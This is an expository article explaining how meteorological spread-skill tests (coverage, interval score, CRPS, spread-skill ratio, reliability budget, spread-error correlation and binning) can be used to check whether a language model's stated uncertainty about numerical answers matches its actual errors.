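# Spread-skill tests for language model uncertainty

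## What a spread-skill test asks

A spread-skill test compares the uncertainty a forecaster reports with the errors the forecaster then makes. Meteorologists developed these tests for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts of the same quantity. The average of these forecasts, or members, is called the ensemble mean and usually serves as the central estimate. Spread is the size of the reported uncertainty, most often the standard deviation of the members. Skill here means the accuracy of the central estimate, measured by its error. If the spread is informative, forecasts with a small spread should on the whole be closer to the truth than forecasts with a large one, and the errors should be about as large as the spread implies. The same two expectations apply when a user asks a large language model for a number and for some indication of how far off that number may be.

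A language model asked how many people visited a city museum last year can report its uncertainty about the answer in three ways.

- **Stated range.** The model writes 420,000 and adds that the figure has an 80% chance of lying between 345,000 and 495,000. It could also write a standard deviation or a set of quantiles.
- **Repeated answers.** The user asks the question five times, and the model answers 400,000, 430,000, 390,000, 450,000 and 430,000. The mean is again 420,000. The standard deviation of the answers, the repeat spread, is about 24,000.
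- **Verbalized confidence.** The model writes that it is 70% confident that 420,000 is right to within 10%. A percentage attached to a number needs some such tolerance, since an exact hit is very unlikely.

These reports can differ even though they come from the same model and concern the same question. Assuming a normal distribution, the 80% range above corresponds to a standard deviation of about 59,000, more than twice the repeat spread. Repeating the question is a popular check, as MIT News noted in March 2026, but it measures the model's self-confidence, and a model can confidently give the same wrong answer each time.

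### Why one outcome is not enough

Suppose the museum now publishes its count of 480,000. The stated range contains it. All five repeated answers are too low, and the count lies about two and a half standard deviations above their mean. The count is also outside the 10% tolerance. This single count can't show which of the three reports was right, because an 80% range should miss one time in five, and an answer with 70% confidence should be wrong three times in ten. Containing the count also doesn't make a range good, since a range from zero to ten million would have contained it too.

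*Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) treats a forecast as a probability distribution *f* and the true value as a single draw from a distribution *g*. A forecaster is perfect if *f* = *g* on every occasion, but one draw is not enough to identify *g*. Every practical test therefore uses many forecasts to assess reliability, which is the agreement between the reported uncertainty and the observed outcomes.

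A museum's attendance is a fixed number, so the randomness comes from the choice of question. Among all the questions for which a model gives an 80% range, about 80% of the true values should fall inside their ranges.

In *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, Grimit and Mass treat forecast uncertainty as a distribution of errors, of which the observed error is a single sample. They therefore group cases that have something in common, such as a similar spread, and use the errors within each group to estimate the distribution. The result describes an average over the group, so opposite faults within it can cancel.

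### Where the idea came from

The quality of weather forecasts varied greatly from day to day and region to region, so forecasters wanted to know when a three-day forecast, for example, was less trustworthy than usual. Ensembles offered a way to estimate this. In the version that Du (1997) describes, a weather centre runs several forecasts from the same starting time, each from a different but equally probable estimate of the current atmosphere. Where the atmosphere is unstable, small initial differences grow quickly. Wobus and Kalnay (1993), in *Two Years of Operational Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC*, link this growth to forecast error by assuming that, if the model is realistic enough, the instabilities that make a forecast diverge from the real atmosphere also make the ensemble members diverge from one another.

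By their account, Epstein made the first attempt in 1969, with equations for the probability distribution of the model's variables. These required too much computation for any realistic model. In 1974 Leith showed in simulations that even a small number of forecasts, each started from randomly perturbed conditions, could improve the mean forecast and provide an estimate of its error. By 1987 Tennekes and colleagues were insisting that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of the skill".

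In the same year, Kalnay and Dalcher tested the idea on a month of forecasts from five different starting analyses, measuring agreement by the average correlation between members. Agreement predicted forecast quality rather poorly for the Northern Hemisphere as a whole but very well for four smaller regions. The hemisphere usually contains some regions with excellent forecasts and others with poor ones, and a single figure for the whole hemisphere hides these differences. A test can therefore miss a real relationship between agreement and forecast quality by pooling too much data.

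Murphy's 1988 work was part of the same effort, though Dirkson and Buehner cite it for a different comparison, between the average ensemble variance and the mean squared error of the ensemble mean. Wobus and Kalnay report that Barker (1991) ran ensembles of about a hundred members under ideal conditions, with one model producing both the forecasts and the "weather" being predicted. Even so, the correlation between spread and error over the first ten days was only 0.35 to 0.55. Houtekamer showed in 1993 that such correlations have a theoretical limit even for a perfect ensemble. According to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Spread skill correlation*, this is because spread estimates the expected difference between the ensemble mean and the outcome, not the difference in an individual case.

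A modest correlation can still be useful. From 1990 the US National Meteorological Center issued real-time predictions of its own forecast skill, based mainly on how well its forecast agreed with those of other centres. In March 1993 the system correctly predicted that forecasts of a great blizzard on the US east coast would be good. Meteorologists are still studying the subject. *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* introduces a new measure of whether changes in spread reliably indicate changes in error.

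### Size, order and sharpness

Uncertainty reports can be good in one respect and bad in another. Suppose three forecasters give identical answers to a large set of questions, half easy and half hard. Their root-mean-square error is 2 units on the easy questions, 14 on the hard ones, and 10 overall. The forecasters differ only in the standard deviations they report.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Root mean square, all questions | Plain average, all questions |
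|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error (root mean square) | 2 | 14 | 10 | – |
| Spread from forecaster A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Spread from forecaster B | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Spread from forecaster C | 2 | 14 | 10 | 8 |

Forecaster A's reported spreads match the average size of its errors over the whole set, but they don't help a user decide which answers to check. Forecaster B reports larger spreads where its errors are larger, but every spread is half what it should be, so a safety margin based on them would be too small.

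Sharpness is the narrowness of the reported uncertainty. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) calls it "a property of the forecast itself", so anyone can compute it before the outcome is known. Sharpness is a merit only in reliable reports: B is the sharpest of the three, but also the only one whose spreads are too small on average. A and C both have spreads of the right average size, and C is sharper because C separates the easy questions from the hard ones. The aim is therefore to maximize sharpness while maintaining reliability, which Dirkson and Buehner trace to Gneiting and colleagues (2007).

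How much each property matters depends on the use. A chemist who wants to measure the molecules with the least trustworthy predictions needs only the order. An engineer designing a flood barrier needs the size, and *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) is about river forecasts whose spread is the wrong size at extreme flows. Its "under-dispersion factor" is roughly the standard deviation of the errors divided by the spread, calculated separately for each tenth of the range of flows. Forecaster B would get a factor of 2.

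### Scoring ranges and distributions

For stated ranges the simplest measure is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside. With ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and true values $y_i$ on $N$ questions,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if not. A set of 80% ranges should have a coverage near 0.8. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), the coverage of language models' ranges was consistently below the level requested.

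A model could reach exactly 80% coverage without giving useful ranges, by making them enormous on eight questions out of ten and sure to miss on the other two. Researchers therefore tend to report the mean width, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i - l_i)$, alongside coverage as a measure of sharpness, as *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) does. But if one model has better coverage and another has narrower ranges, these two measures don't determine which model is better.

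The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, combines them. For a range that should contain the truth with probability $1-\alpha$,

$$\text{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

A lower score is better. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) explains that the score equals the width of the range when the truth lies inside it, and grows in proportion to the distance when the truth lies outside. The 80% range for the museum has $\alpha = 0.2$ and a width of 150,000. The true count of 480,000 lies inside the range, so the score is 150,000. If the count had been 515,000, which is 20,000 above the upper end, a penalty of ten times 20,000 would have raised the score to 350,000.

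The factor $2/\alpha$ makes honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper end by one visitor. This always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 10 if the truth lies above the range. The two effects balance when the probability of a truth above the range is 10%. If the forecaster believes that probability is higher, widening the range improves the expected score, and if lower, narrowing does. The same argument holds at the lower end. The best range to report therefore leaves 10% on each side, which is the 80% range the forecaster actually believes. Statisticians call a score proper if an honest report always has the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

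A full distribution calls for a different formula. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is strictly proper, and it compares the forecast with the truth at every possible threshold $x$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability that the forecast gives to values of $x$ or less. A distribution that is too narrow piles up squared differences between its centre and the truth, and one that is too wide piles them up on both sides of the truth. For a single number with no uncertainty the CRPS is just the absolute error, as *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) points out. For a set of $n$ answers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) uses the estimate

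$$\widehat{\text{CRPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

The first term is the average error of the answers, and the second, which is subtracted, measures how much the answers differ from each other. For the museum, the single answer of 420,000 scores 60,000 visitors. The five repeated answers have an average error of 60,000 and a second term of 15,000, so they score 45,000. The stated range, treated as a normal distribution, scores about 36,000. These scores are for one question, and ranking the three kinds of report requires averaging their scores over many questions.

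The CRPS has the same units as the quantity being estimated, so in an average across questions, one about millions of people would outweigh one about kilograms. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark that scores distributions stated by language models, handles this by dividing a model's average CRPS by that of a statistical baseline.

If the true values follow the reported distributions, systematically widening or narrowing those distributions cannot improve the expected value of a proper score. But a bad score does not show what went wrong, because inaccurate central answers, spreads of the wrong size and spreads in the wrong order all raise the CRPS. Spread-skill tests examine the spread separately.

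### The names in language-model research

Developers of machine-learning weather models adopted the meteorologists' tests under their original names. *GenCast* (2023) reports a "spread/skill ratio" for its ensemble forecasts, as well as rank histograms, which show how often the true value falls at each position among the sorted members. A search of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no work that applies either name to a language model's own answers. The search was not exhaustive, and several works come close.

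Some papers share the vocabulary of spread-skill tests but examine something else. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) includes rank histograms in a study of language models' decisions, but they check the statistical model that the study fits to those decisions. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses "ensemble spread" to mean the improvement in prediction that comes from pooling the members, which are separate language models that assign probabilities to the next word or word fragment. The paper is relevant to numerical answers in one way, because it separates the error that disagreement reveals from the error that all members share, which disagreement cannot reveal.

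Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, comes closer to a spread-skill test, using his own company's product. Seven investment "frameworks", all running on Google's Gemini models, forecast the returns of 232 assets in four batches, and Ramdowar compared the standard deviation of the seven forecasts with the later error. The mean error was 10.31 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement and 21.05 in the quarter with the most. Disagreement therefore picked out assets that were hard to forecast, but it gave no clear evidence of when the seven forecasts were better than a trivial one, because a forecast of no price change had errors of 9.89 and 21.15 points in the same two groups. Past volatility predicted error better over the four batches together, with an error of 7.97 points in the calmest quarter, but that advantage nearly disappeared when Ramdowar left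 out the first batch.

The closest counterpart for a single model's own report of its uncertainty is *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026). Busch, Tacke and colleagues asked seven language models to predict chemical properties and give a standard deviation with each prediction. They tested whether larger stated deviations went with larger errors, but not whether the deviations matched the errors in size.

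## Comparing average spread with average error

The most basic spread-skill test compares the average squared spread with the average squared error over the same large set of questions. The two are not equal even for a perfect ensemble. With five repeated answers per question, the squared error of the mean answer should average 1.2 times the variance of the answers, so a tester who expects equality will find fault with a model whose spread is right.

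### The spread-error equation

The factor of 1.2 follows from exchangeability, the property that the true value behaves statistically like one more member of the ensemble. Suppose that for each question someone writes the true value and the five answers on six unlabelled cards. If they are exchangeable, no rule can identify the true value from the numbers alone more than one time in six in the long run. *Why should ensemble spread match the RMSE of the ensemble mean?* (Fortin, Abaza and colleagues, 2014) derives the equation from this assumption, and Dirkson and Buehner gave an independent proof.

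A short proof needs only squared distances. For one question with true value $y$, let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the answers, $\bar{x}$ their mean, and

$$S^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

their variance. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes $S^2$ unbiased: its average over many samples equals the variance of the distribution that the answers come from. For any set of numbers,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y)^2 = (\bar{x}-y)^2 + \frac{n-1}{n}S^2.$$

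The left side is the average squared distance between the answers and the truth. It equals the squared error of the mean plus the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, because the cross terms add up to zero. For the five museum answers from the previous section, in thousands of visitors, the average squared distance from the true count of 480 is 4,080. The squared error of the mean is 60², or 3,600. The other 480 is the scatter around the mean, which is four-fifths of the variance of 600.

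Now take two answers to the same question and call their expected squared difference $2v$. The variance $S^2$ equals half the average squared difference over all pairs of answers, so its expected value is $v$. Under exchangeability the truth differs from an answer by as much, on average, as one answer differs from another, so the expected value of $(x_i-y)^2$ is also $2v$. Substituting both values gives

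$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{x}-y)^2\right] = 2v - \frac{n-1}{n}v = \frac{n+1}{n}\,v.$$

*Using ensemble data assimilation to diagnose flow-dependent forecast reliability* (Rodwell, 2016) explains the two parts of this result with a picture. The members are independent draws from a distribution whose mean is not known exactly. The truth differs from that mean, which contributes $v$ to the squared error. The ensemble mean also differs from the distribution's mean, because it averages only $n$ draws, and this adds $v/n$. The second part is half as large as the first with two answers per question, and 2% as large with 50.

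The proof uses exchangeability only to match two average squared distances. The equation can therefore also hold for an unreliable forecast whose faults cancel.

### The spread-skill ratio

Dividing the two sides of the equation, and taking the root, gives the spread-skill ratio. For $N$ questions, with $S_k^2$, $\bar{x}_k$ and $y_k$ belonging to question $k$,

$$\text{SSR} = \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}\;\frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} S_k^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}(\bar{x}_k-y_k)^2}}.$$

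The target is 1. A lower value means that the ensemble is under-dispersed or that something else has enlarged the error, and a higher value means that the ensemble is over-dispersed. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses this form for its weather model, Atlas.

Suppose a language model answers each question five times and the average variance of its answers is 4. The expected squared error of the mean answer is then 1.2 × 4 = 4.8. If the observed mean squared error is 16, the ratio of expected to observed root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{4.8/16}$, or 0.55, so the errors are nearly twice as large as expected from the spread of the answers.

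Without the correction for ensemble size, a perfect five-answer ensemble would have a ratio of 0.91. The ratio would fall to 0.82 if the tester's software also divided by $n$ when computing variance, as NumPy does by default. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) divides by $n$ but compensates with a larger factor, $\sqrt{(n+1)/(n-1)}$, which gives the same ratio as dividing by $n-1$ and applying the correction above.

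Another convention leaves the variance unchanged and subtracts $S^2/n$ from the squared error. *Xaurora* (Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, 2026) and *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) both use it. Both conventions give a perfect ensemble a ratio of 1, but they give different ratios for other ensembles. In the example above, the second gives $\sqrt{4/(16-0.8)}$, or 0.51 instead of 0.55. With 50 members the gap would be less than 0.01, so the choice matters mainly for small ensembles, such as the handful of answers a language-model user can collect.

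The order of averaging and taking roots matters more. The equation relates expected squares, so the variances have to be averaged before taking the root. Fortin and colleagues wrote their paper because some meteorologists and hydrologists were averaging the standard deviations instead. Forecaster C in the previous section has spreads of the right size on both easy and hard questions, but their plain average is 8 and its root-mean-square error is 10, which would give a ratio of 0.8. A plain average never exceeds the root mean square, so this mistake makes a forecaster look less dispersed than it is.

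The mistake affects small ensembles even when every question is equally hard. The standard deviation of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 6% too low, and the standard deviation of two draws is 20% too low, although the variance is unbiased in both cases.

As with the CRPS, questions about large quantities dominate the average, and squaring makes this worse. Weather forecasters avoid this by calculating a separate ratio for each variable, such as temperature or wind. Someone testing a language model on mixed quantities would have to do the same or first put the answers on a common scale.

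### Standard deviations that a model states

The factor $(n+1)/n$ is needed only because the mean of a few answers is an imprecise estimate of the mean of their distribution. A model that writes "420,000, with a standard deviation of 59,000" gives the mean directly, so the $v/n$ term disappears. If the statement is reliable, the expected squared error is the stated variance, and the ratio is the root-mean-square stated deviation divided by the root-mean-square error. Applying the factor for five answers would inflate this ratio by about 10%.

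This holds if the central estimate is the mean of the stated distribution. For a skewed distribution, a model might instead give the median or the most likely value. The squared distance between that value and the mean then adds to the expected squared error.

Some models state quantiles. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* recovers the mean and variance by integrating over the quantile function $F^{-1}(\alpha)$, the value that the outcome stays below with probability $\alpha$:

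$$\mu = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(\alpha)\,d\alpha, \qquad \sigma^2 = \int_0^1 \left(F^{-1}(\alpha)-\mu\right)^2 d\alpha.$$

With only a few quantiles, the result depends on how the tester fills in the tails. If the museum distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 59,000, its 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles are about 345,000, 389,000, 420,000, 451,000 and 495,000. Giving each a fifth of the probability yields a standard deviation of only 51,000. This calculation alone would make the model appear under-dispersed by 12%.

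### Bias and errors in the answer key

The central estimate can be wrong for reasons that the spread isn't meant to cover. The simplest kind of error shared by all the answers is a constant bias. If a model overestimates every attendance by the same amount $b$, all five answers to a question shift by $b$, so their variance stays the same while the expected squared error grows by $b^2$.

Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. A museum's published count may leave out visitors who came in free, and a laboratory value has measurement error. If the key's errors average zero, have variance $\sigma_o^2$, and are independent of both the truth and the model's answers, then the expected squared distance between the mean answer and the key is

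$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{x}-y_{\text{key}})^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{n+1}{n}\,v + \sigma_o^2,$$

provided that the answers are exchangeable with the truth once the tester has removed the bias.

*Reliability in ensemble data assimilation* (Rodwell, Lang and colleagues, 2015) turns this sum into a diagnostic called the reliability budget. The researchers needed it for 12-hour forecasts, whose errors are so small that observation errors no longer seem negligible. The budget splits the mean squared departure from the observations into squared bias, ensemble variance (corrected for ensemble size), observation error and a residual. For a reliable ensemble, the expected residual is zero.

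Suppose the squared bias in the example is 3 and the noise in the answer key has a variance of 2. The budget is then as follows.

| Part of the mean squared departure | Value |
|---|---|
| Squared bias | 3 |
| Answer-key noise | 2 |
| Variance of the answers, times 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Residual | 6.2 |
| Total | 16 |

Removing the bias and the noise leaves a squared error of 11 and raises the ratio from 0.55 to $\sqrt{4.8/11}$, or 0.66. The two corrections explain part of the shortfall, but the answers still vary too little for the size of the remaining errors.

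Which ratio to quote depends on the purpose. A user who takes the model's answers uncorrected is affected by the bias but not by the noise in the answer key. The ratio for that user should therefore subtract only the noise from the error, which gives 0.59. A developer could bring this ratio to 1 by multiplying the spread by 1.7, but every answer would still be biased. Shifting the answers to remove the bias and multiplying the spread by only 1.5 would make the reports both more accurate and sharper. Rodwell warns against the first approach, noting that forecasters who neglect bias may inflate the ensemble variance until it matches the squared error.

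Bias needs a separate estimate for each kind of question. A model that overestimates museum attendance by 3 units and underestimates theatre attendance by 3 units has an average bias of zero over the two, but a squared bias of 9 on each. For the same reason, Dirkson and Buehner note that the budget has to be computed at individual locations before it is averaged over a region. When a group has very few questions, its average error contains chance as well as bias, so subtracting it removes too much. To compensate, Dirkson and Buehner's version of the budget multiplies what is left of the squared departure by $N/(N-1)$, which increases it by 2% for a group of 50 questions and 25% for a group of five.

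Seasonal forecasters often remove bias before comparing forecasts with observations. As *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) describes, they usually subtract the model's own long-run average from the forecast and the observed long-run average from the observation, then compare the resulting anomalies.

Estimating the noise in an answer key requires outside evidence. If two independent sources exist for the same quantities, half of their average squared difference estimates the noise variance of each, so a noise variance of 2 corresponds to an average squared difference of 4. Choosing a convenient value instead would make the test worthless, since assuming a noise variance of 8.2 in the example would give a ratio of exactly 1.

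The assumption of independence is also less safe for language models than for thermometers, because a model may have learned its answer from the source used for the answer key. The model then repeats the key's mistakes, so they don't add to the measured error, and subtracting the noise variance makes the model look more accurate than it is.

Rodwell applied both the ordinary comparison of spread and error and the budget to 54 cases in which the initial conditions favoured large thunderstorm systems over North America. Six-day forecasts for Europe tend to be worse in these conditions. In forecasts one to five days ahead, spread and error broadly agreed. There were signs of too little spread near western Europe on the fifth day, but they were not statistically significant. The 12-hour budget, computed with wind measurements from aircraft, gave a clearer result. Around the Great Lakes, the residual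 was about twice the ensemble variance, equivalent to a corrected ratio of roughly 0.58. Noisier observations could in principle have produced the same residual, but Rodwell considered this unlikely because aircraft measure wind quite accurately and many cross the region.

### Ratios in recent AI weather models

Developers of AI weather models usually report the ratio as a curve over lead time, or how far ahead the model is forecasting. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) gives values for six variables. They are only 0.43 to 0.68 for the model's estimate of the current weather, but 0.91 to 1.10 one day ahead. The average over days one to ten is 0.92 for temperature near the ground and 0.96 or 0.97 for the other five variables.

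Ensembles that leave out a source of uncertainty often have a low ratio in the first days. *Xaurora*, which starts all its members from the same estimate of the current atmosphere, is under-dispersed at short lead times and reaches a ratio of about 1 after 15 days. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) has ratios near 1 overall but is under-dispersed between 24 and 200 hours ahead, and its developers suggest the same cause.

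The ratio also depends on what the forecaster averages before computing it. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) tests four ensembles made by randomly changing the internal parameters of existing single-forecast models. Ten days ahead, the ratios for individual grid points are between 0.94 and 1.11. For the average over the whole map, the same four ensembles have ratios from 0.66 to 3.2. Each member is slightly too high or too low almost everywhere. At a single grid point, local differences are much larger than this offset, but averaging over the map cancels them and leaves the offset. The same could happen if a language model estimated the attendance of the same hundred museums in each of five conversations. If its estimates were consistently higher in some conversations than in others, the spread could be right for each museum and far too large for the total.

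## Testing whether spread rises and falls with error

A spread-skill ratio of 1 does not show whether the spread is larger on questions where the errors tend to be larger. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. The errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on the easy questions and 3 on the hard ones, or 2.24 overall. Three forecasters give identical answers and differ only in the standard deviations they state. The informed forecaster states 1 on every easy question and 3 on every hard one. The constant forecaster always states 2.24. The random forecaster tosses a coin for each question to choose between 1 and 3.

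| | Informed | Constant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-skill ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage of 90% ranges, all questions | 90% | 89% | 80% |
| Coverage on easy questions | 90% | almost 100% | 95% |
| Coverage on hard questions | 90% | 78% | 66% |
| Average CRPS (lower is better) | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Correlation of spread with size of error | 0.51 | undefined | 0 |

Overall coverage is enough to identify the random forecaster, but the constant forecaster's coverage of 89% is so close to 90% that a tester would need several thousand questions to detect the difference. The CRPS ranks all three forecasters correctly, though the informed forecaster scores only 7% better than the constant one. Grimit and Mass found a similar gain in a simulation, where a perfect ensemble of 50 members scored 6% better than a forecast based on the overall distribution of past errors.

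The correlation between spread and the size of the error is only 0.51 for the informed forecaster, even though its spreads are exactly right, so a correlation well below 1 doesn't show that the spreads are wrong.

### How high the correlation can go

The limit follows from a model of a faultless forecaster. Write the error on a question as $e = \sigma Z$, where $\sigma$ is the stated standard deviation and $Z$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The average of $|Z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, so

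$$\text{Cov}(\sigma,|e|) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\text{Var}(\sigma), \qquad \text{Var}(|e|) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma]^2.$$

Dividing the squared covariance by the two variances gives

$$r^2 = \frac{\frac{2}{\pi}(1-g)}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}\,g}, \qquad g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}.$$

The ratio $g$ is 1 if the spread never changes and falls towards 0 as the spread varies more. For the informed forecaster, $g$ is 4/5, which gives the 0.51 in the table.

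Houtekamer assumed in 1993 that the spread is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. If that logarithm has standard deviation $\beta$, then $g = e^{-\beta^2}$ and the correlation ceiling is

$$r^2 = \frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\left(1-e^{-\beta^2}\right)}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}\,e^{-\beta^2}}.$$

An ensemble of five answers has a lower ceiling, because the standard deviation of five numbers is only a rough estimate of $\sigma$.

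| $\beta$ | Middle two-thirds of spreads, relative to the median | Ceiling, spread known exactly | Ceiling, spread estimated from five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 to 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| very large | – | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The correlation cannot exceed 0.80, however much the spread varies, because $Z$ still varies from question to question. Grimit and Mass give 0.3 to 0.5 as the typical $\beta$ of real weather ensembles, so the highest correlation those ensembles can reach is between 0.36 and 0.53.

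Whitaker and Loughe (1998) concluded in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that spread should correlate more strongly with error where it varies more from day to day, and should predict error best when it is unusually large or small. In operational US forecasts, the correlation was indeed stronger in regions where the spread varied more. Two winters of forecasts were too few to explain the variability of the spread, so the researchers also ran a simplified atmospheric model over 21 winters. According to NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts*, the spread of the model's three-day forecasts varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic.

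The same effect would distort comparisons between language models tested on different questions. On a hundred questions about attendance at similar museums, the highest achievable correlation is low because the questions are about equally hard. Adding some questions that the model can answer from memory and some that nobody could answer well would raise the correlation, even if the model's reports on the original hundred stayed the same.

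### The case against the raw correlation

In *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014), Hopson calls this dependence on the system being forecast perhaps the most fatal weakness of the correlation. A low correlation can mean that the spread is uninformative or that the forecasts are all about equally difficult, and it is impossible to tell which from the correlation alone.

The correlation also depends on how the tester defines spread and error. If the tester correlates the variance with the squared error, instead of the standard deviation with the absolute error, the ceiling for very variable spreads falls from 0.80 to $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58. The informed forecaster's correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.40 for the same answers and spreads.

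Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, therefore rescale the correlation:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r - r_{\text{ref}}}{r_{\text{perfect}} - r_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the correlation for a simple alternative, which is zero if its spreads carry no information. $r_{\text{perfect}}$ is the correlation when a randomly chosen ensemble member is treated as the true value for each forecast. This works because the truth should behave like one more member.

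They applied this to European forecasts of rainfall in the Brahmaputra river basin, up to ten days ahead. At one lead time, the correlation was 0.33 and the perfect value was 0.68. At another, the correlation was 0.36 and the perfect value was 0.49. The raw correlations are nearly equal, but with a reference of zero, the score is the correlation divided by the perfect value, which gives 49% and 73%.

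Someone with five answers per question from a language model could do the same by using one answer as the stand-in truth and computing the mean and spread of the other four. When the real truth is used, the correlation should also be based on four answers, since a fifth would make the spread estimate less noisy. For stated distributions, the stand-in truth is a random draw from each distribution.

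Hopson argues for assessing separately whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble and whether the expected error varies with the spread. The ratio $g$ helps with the first question and the rescaled correlation with the second. In his tests on temperature and river flow, statistical correction could make the relationship between spread and error as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but it lost some of the information that the varying spread could have carried.

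### Sorting questions by spread

Averaging over questions with similar spreads removes much of the randomness that limits the correlation. In the binned test, the tester sorts the questions by spread, divides them into bins of equal size, and calculates the root-mean-square spread and error in each bin. If the spread is calculated from repeated answers, it needs the same correction for ensemble size as in the spread-skill ratio. If the forecaster is reliable, the error equals the spread in every bin, apart from sampling noise.

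The informed forecaster's error is 1 in the bin with spread 1 and 3 in the bin with spread 3. The random forecaster's error is 2.24 in both bins. The constant forecaster produces only one bin, which shows that its spread cannot separate any questions. If a forecaster's spreads were all half the right size, the error would be twice the spread in every bin.

Each bin needs to contain a fairly large number of questions. If the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, the root-mean-square error has a standard error of about 10% of its value in a bin of 50 independent questions, and about 2% in a bin of 1,000.

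Roulston (2005), in *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts*, grouped forecasts into blocks of 1,000. He used European ensemble forecasts for 2,911 points over North America on each day of 2004 and measured the absolute error of the single unperturbed forecast. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, roughly 5.5 km up, the correlation between spread and error four days ahead was 0.43, but the average error of the blocks rose nearly in a straight line with their average spread. Roulston points out that a slope below 1 in such a plot does not indicate excessive spread, because the mean absolute error of a normal distribution is only 0.80 times its standard deviation.

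Jewson, in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, warns that the correlation can be high even when the spread is useless in practice because it varies so little compared with the average uncertainty. With normal errors, the raw correlation can't be high in such a case. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is at most 0.13. But the correlation between bin averages could still be close to 1, so it is worth checking how much the error changes from the lowest bin to the highest, as well as how straight the line is. Jewson measures how much the spread varies by dividing the standard deviation of the spreads by their mean, after correcting the spreads against past errors. For the informed forecaster, this ratio is 0.5.

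### Regressing squared error on variance

A regression summarizes the same relationship in two numbers. It assumes that the expected squared error is a linear function of the ensemble variance $S^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] = c + d\,S^2.$$

The constant $c$ is the part of the squared error that does not change with the spread. The slope $d$ is the increase in squared error for each unit of variance. A reliable stated variance has $c = 0$ and $d = 1$, while the random forecaster has $c = 5$ and $d = 0$.

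In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (2005), Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues used this equation to correct two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. They chose $c$ and $d$, together with weights for the five ensemble members, to minimize the average CRPS over the previous 40 days of forecasts. They preferred this to the more common maximum-likelihood fit, which gave unnecessarily wide ranges.

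Over six months, the correlation between variance and squared error was 0.33 for individual forecasts and 0.52 for daily averages over the region. In one 40-day period it dropped to 0.11. The fitted slope for that period was 0.00 and the constant was 5.74, so the corrected forecast had a standard deviation of 2.4 millibars regardless of the ensemble's spread. At Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five members' forecasts spanned 13.1 millibars. The corrected range was only 4.6 millibars wide and still contained the observed pressure. Both ranges were meant to contain the observed pressure two-thirds of the time.

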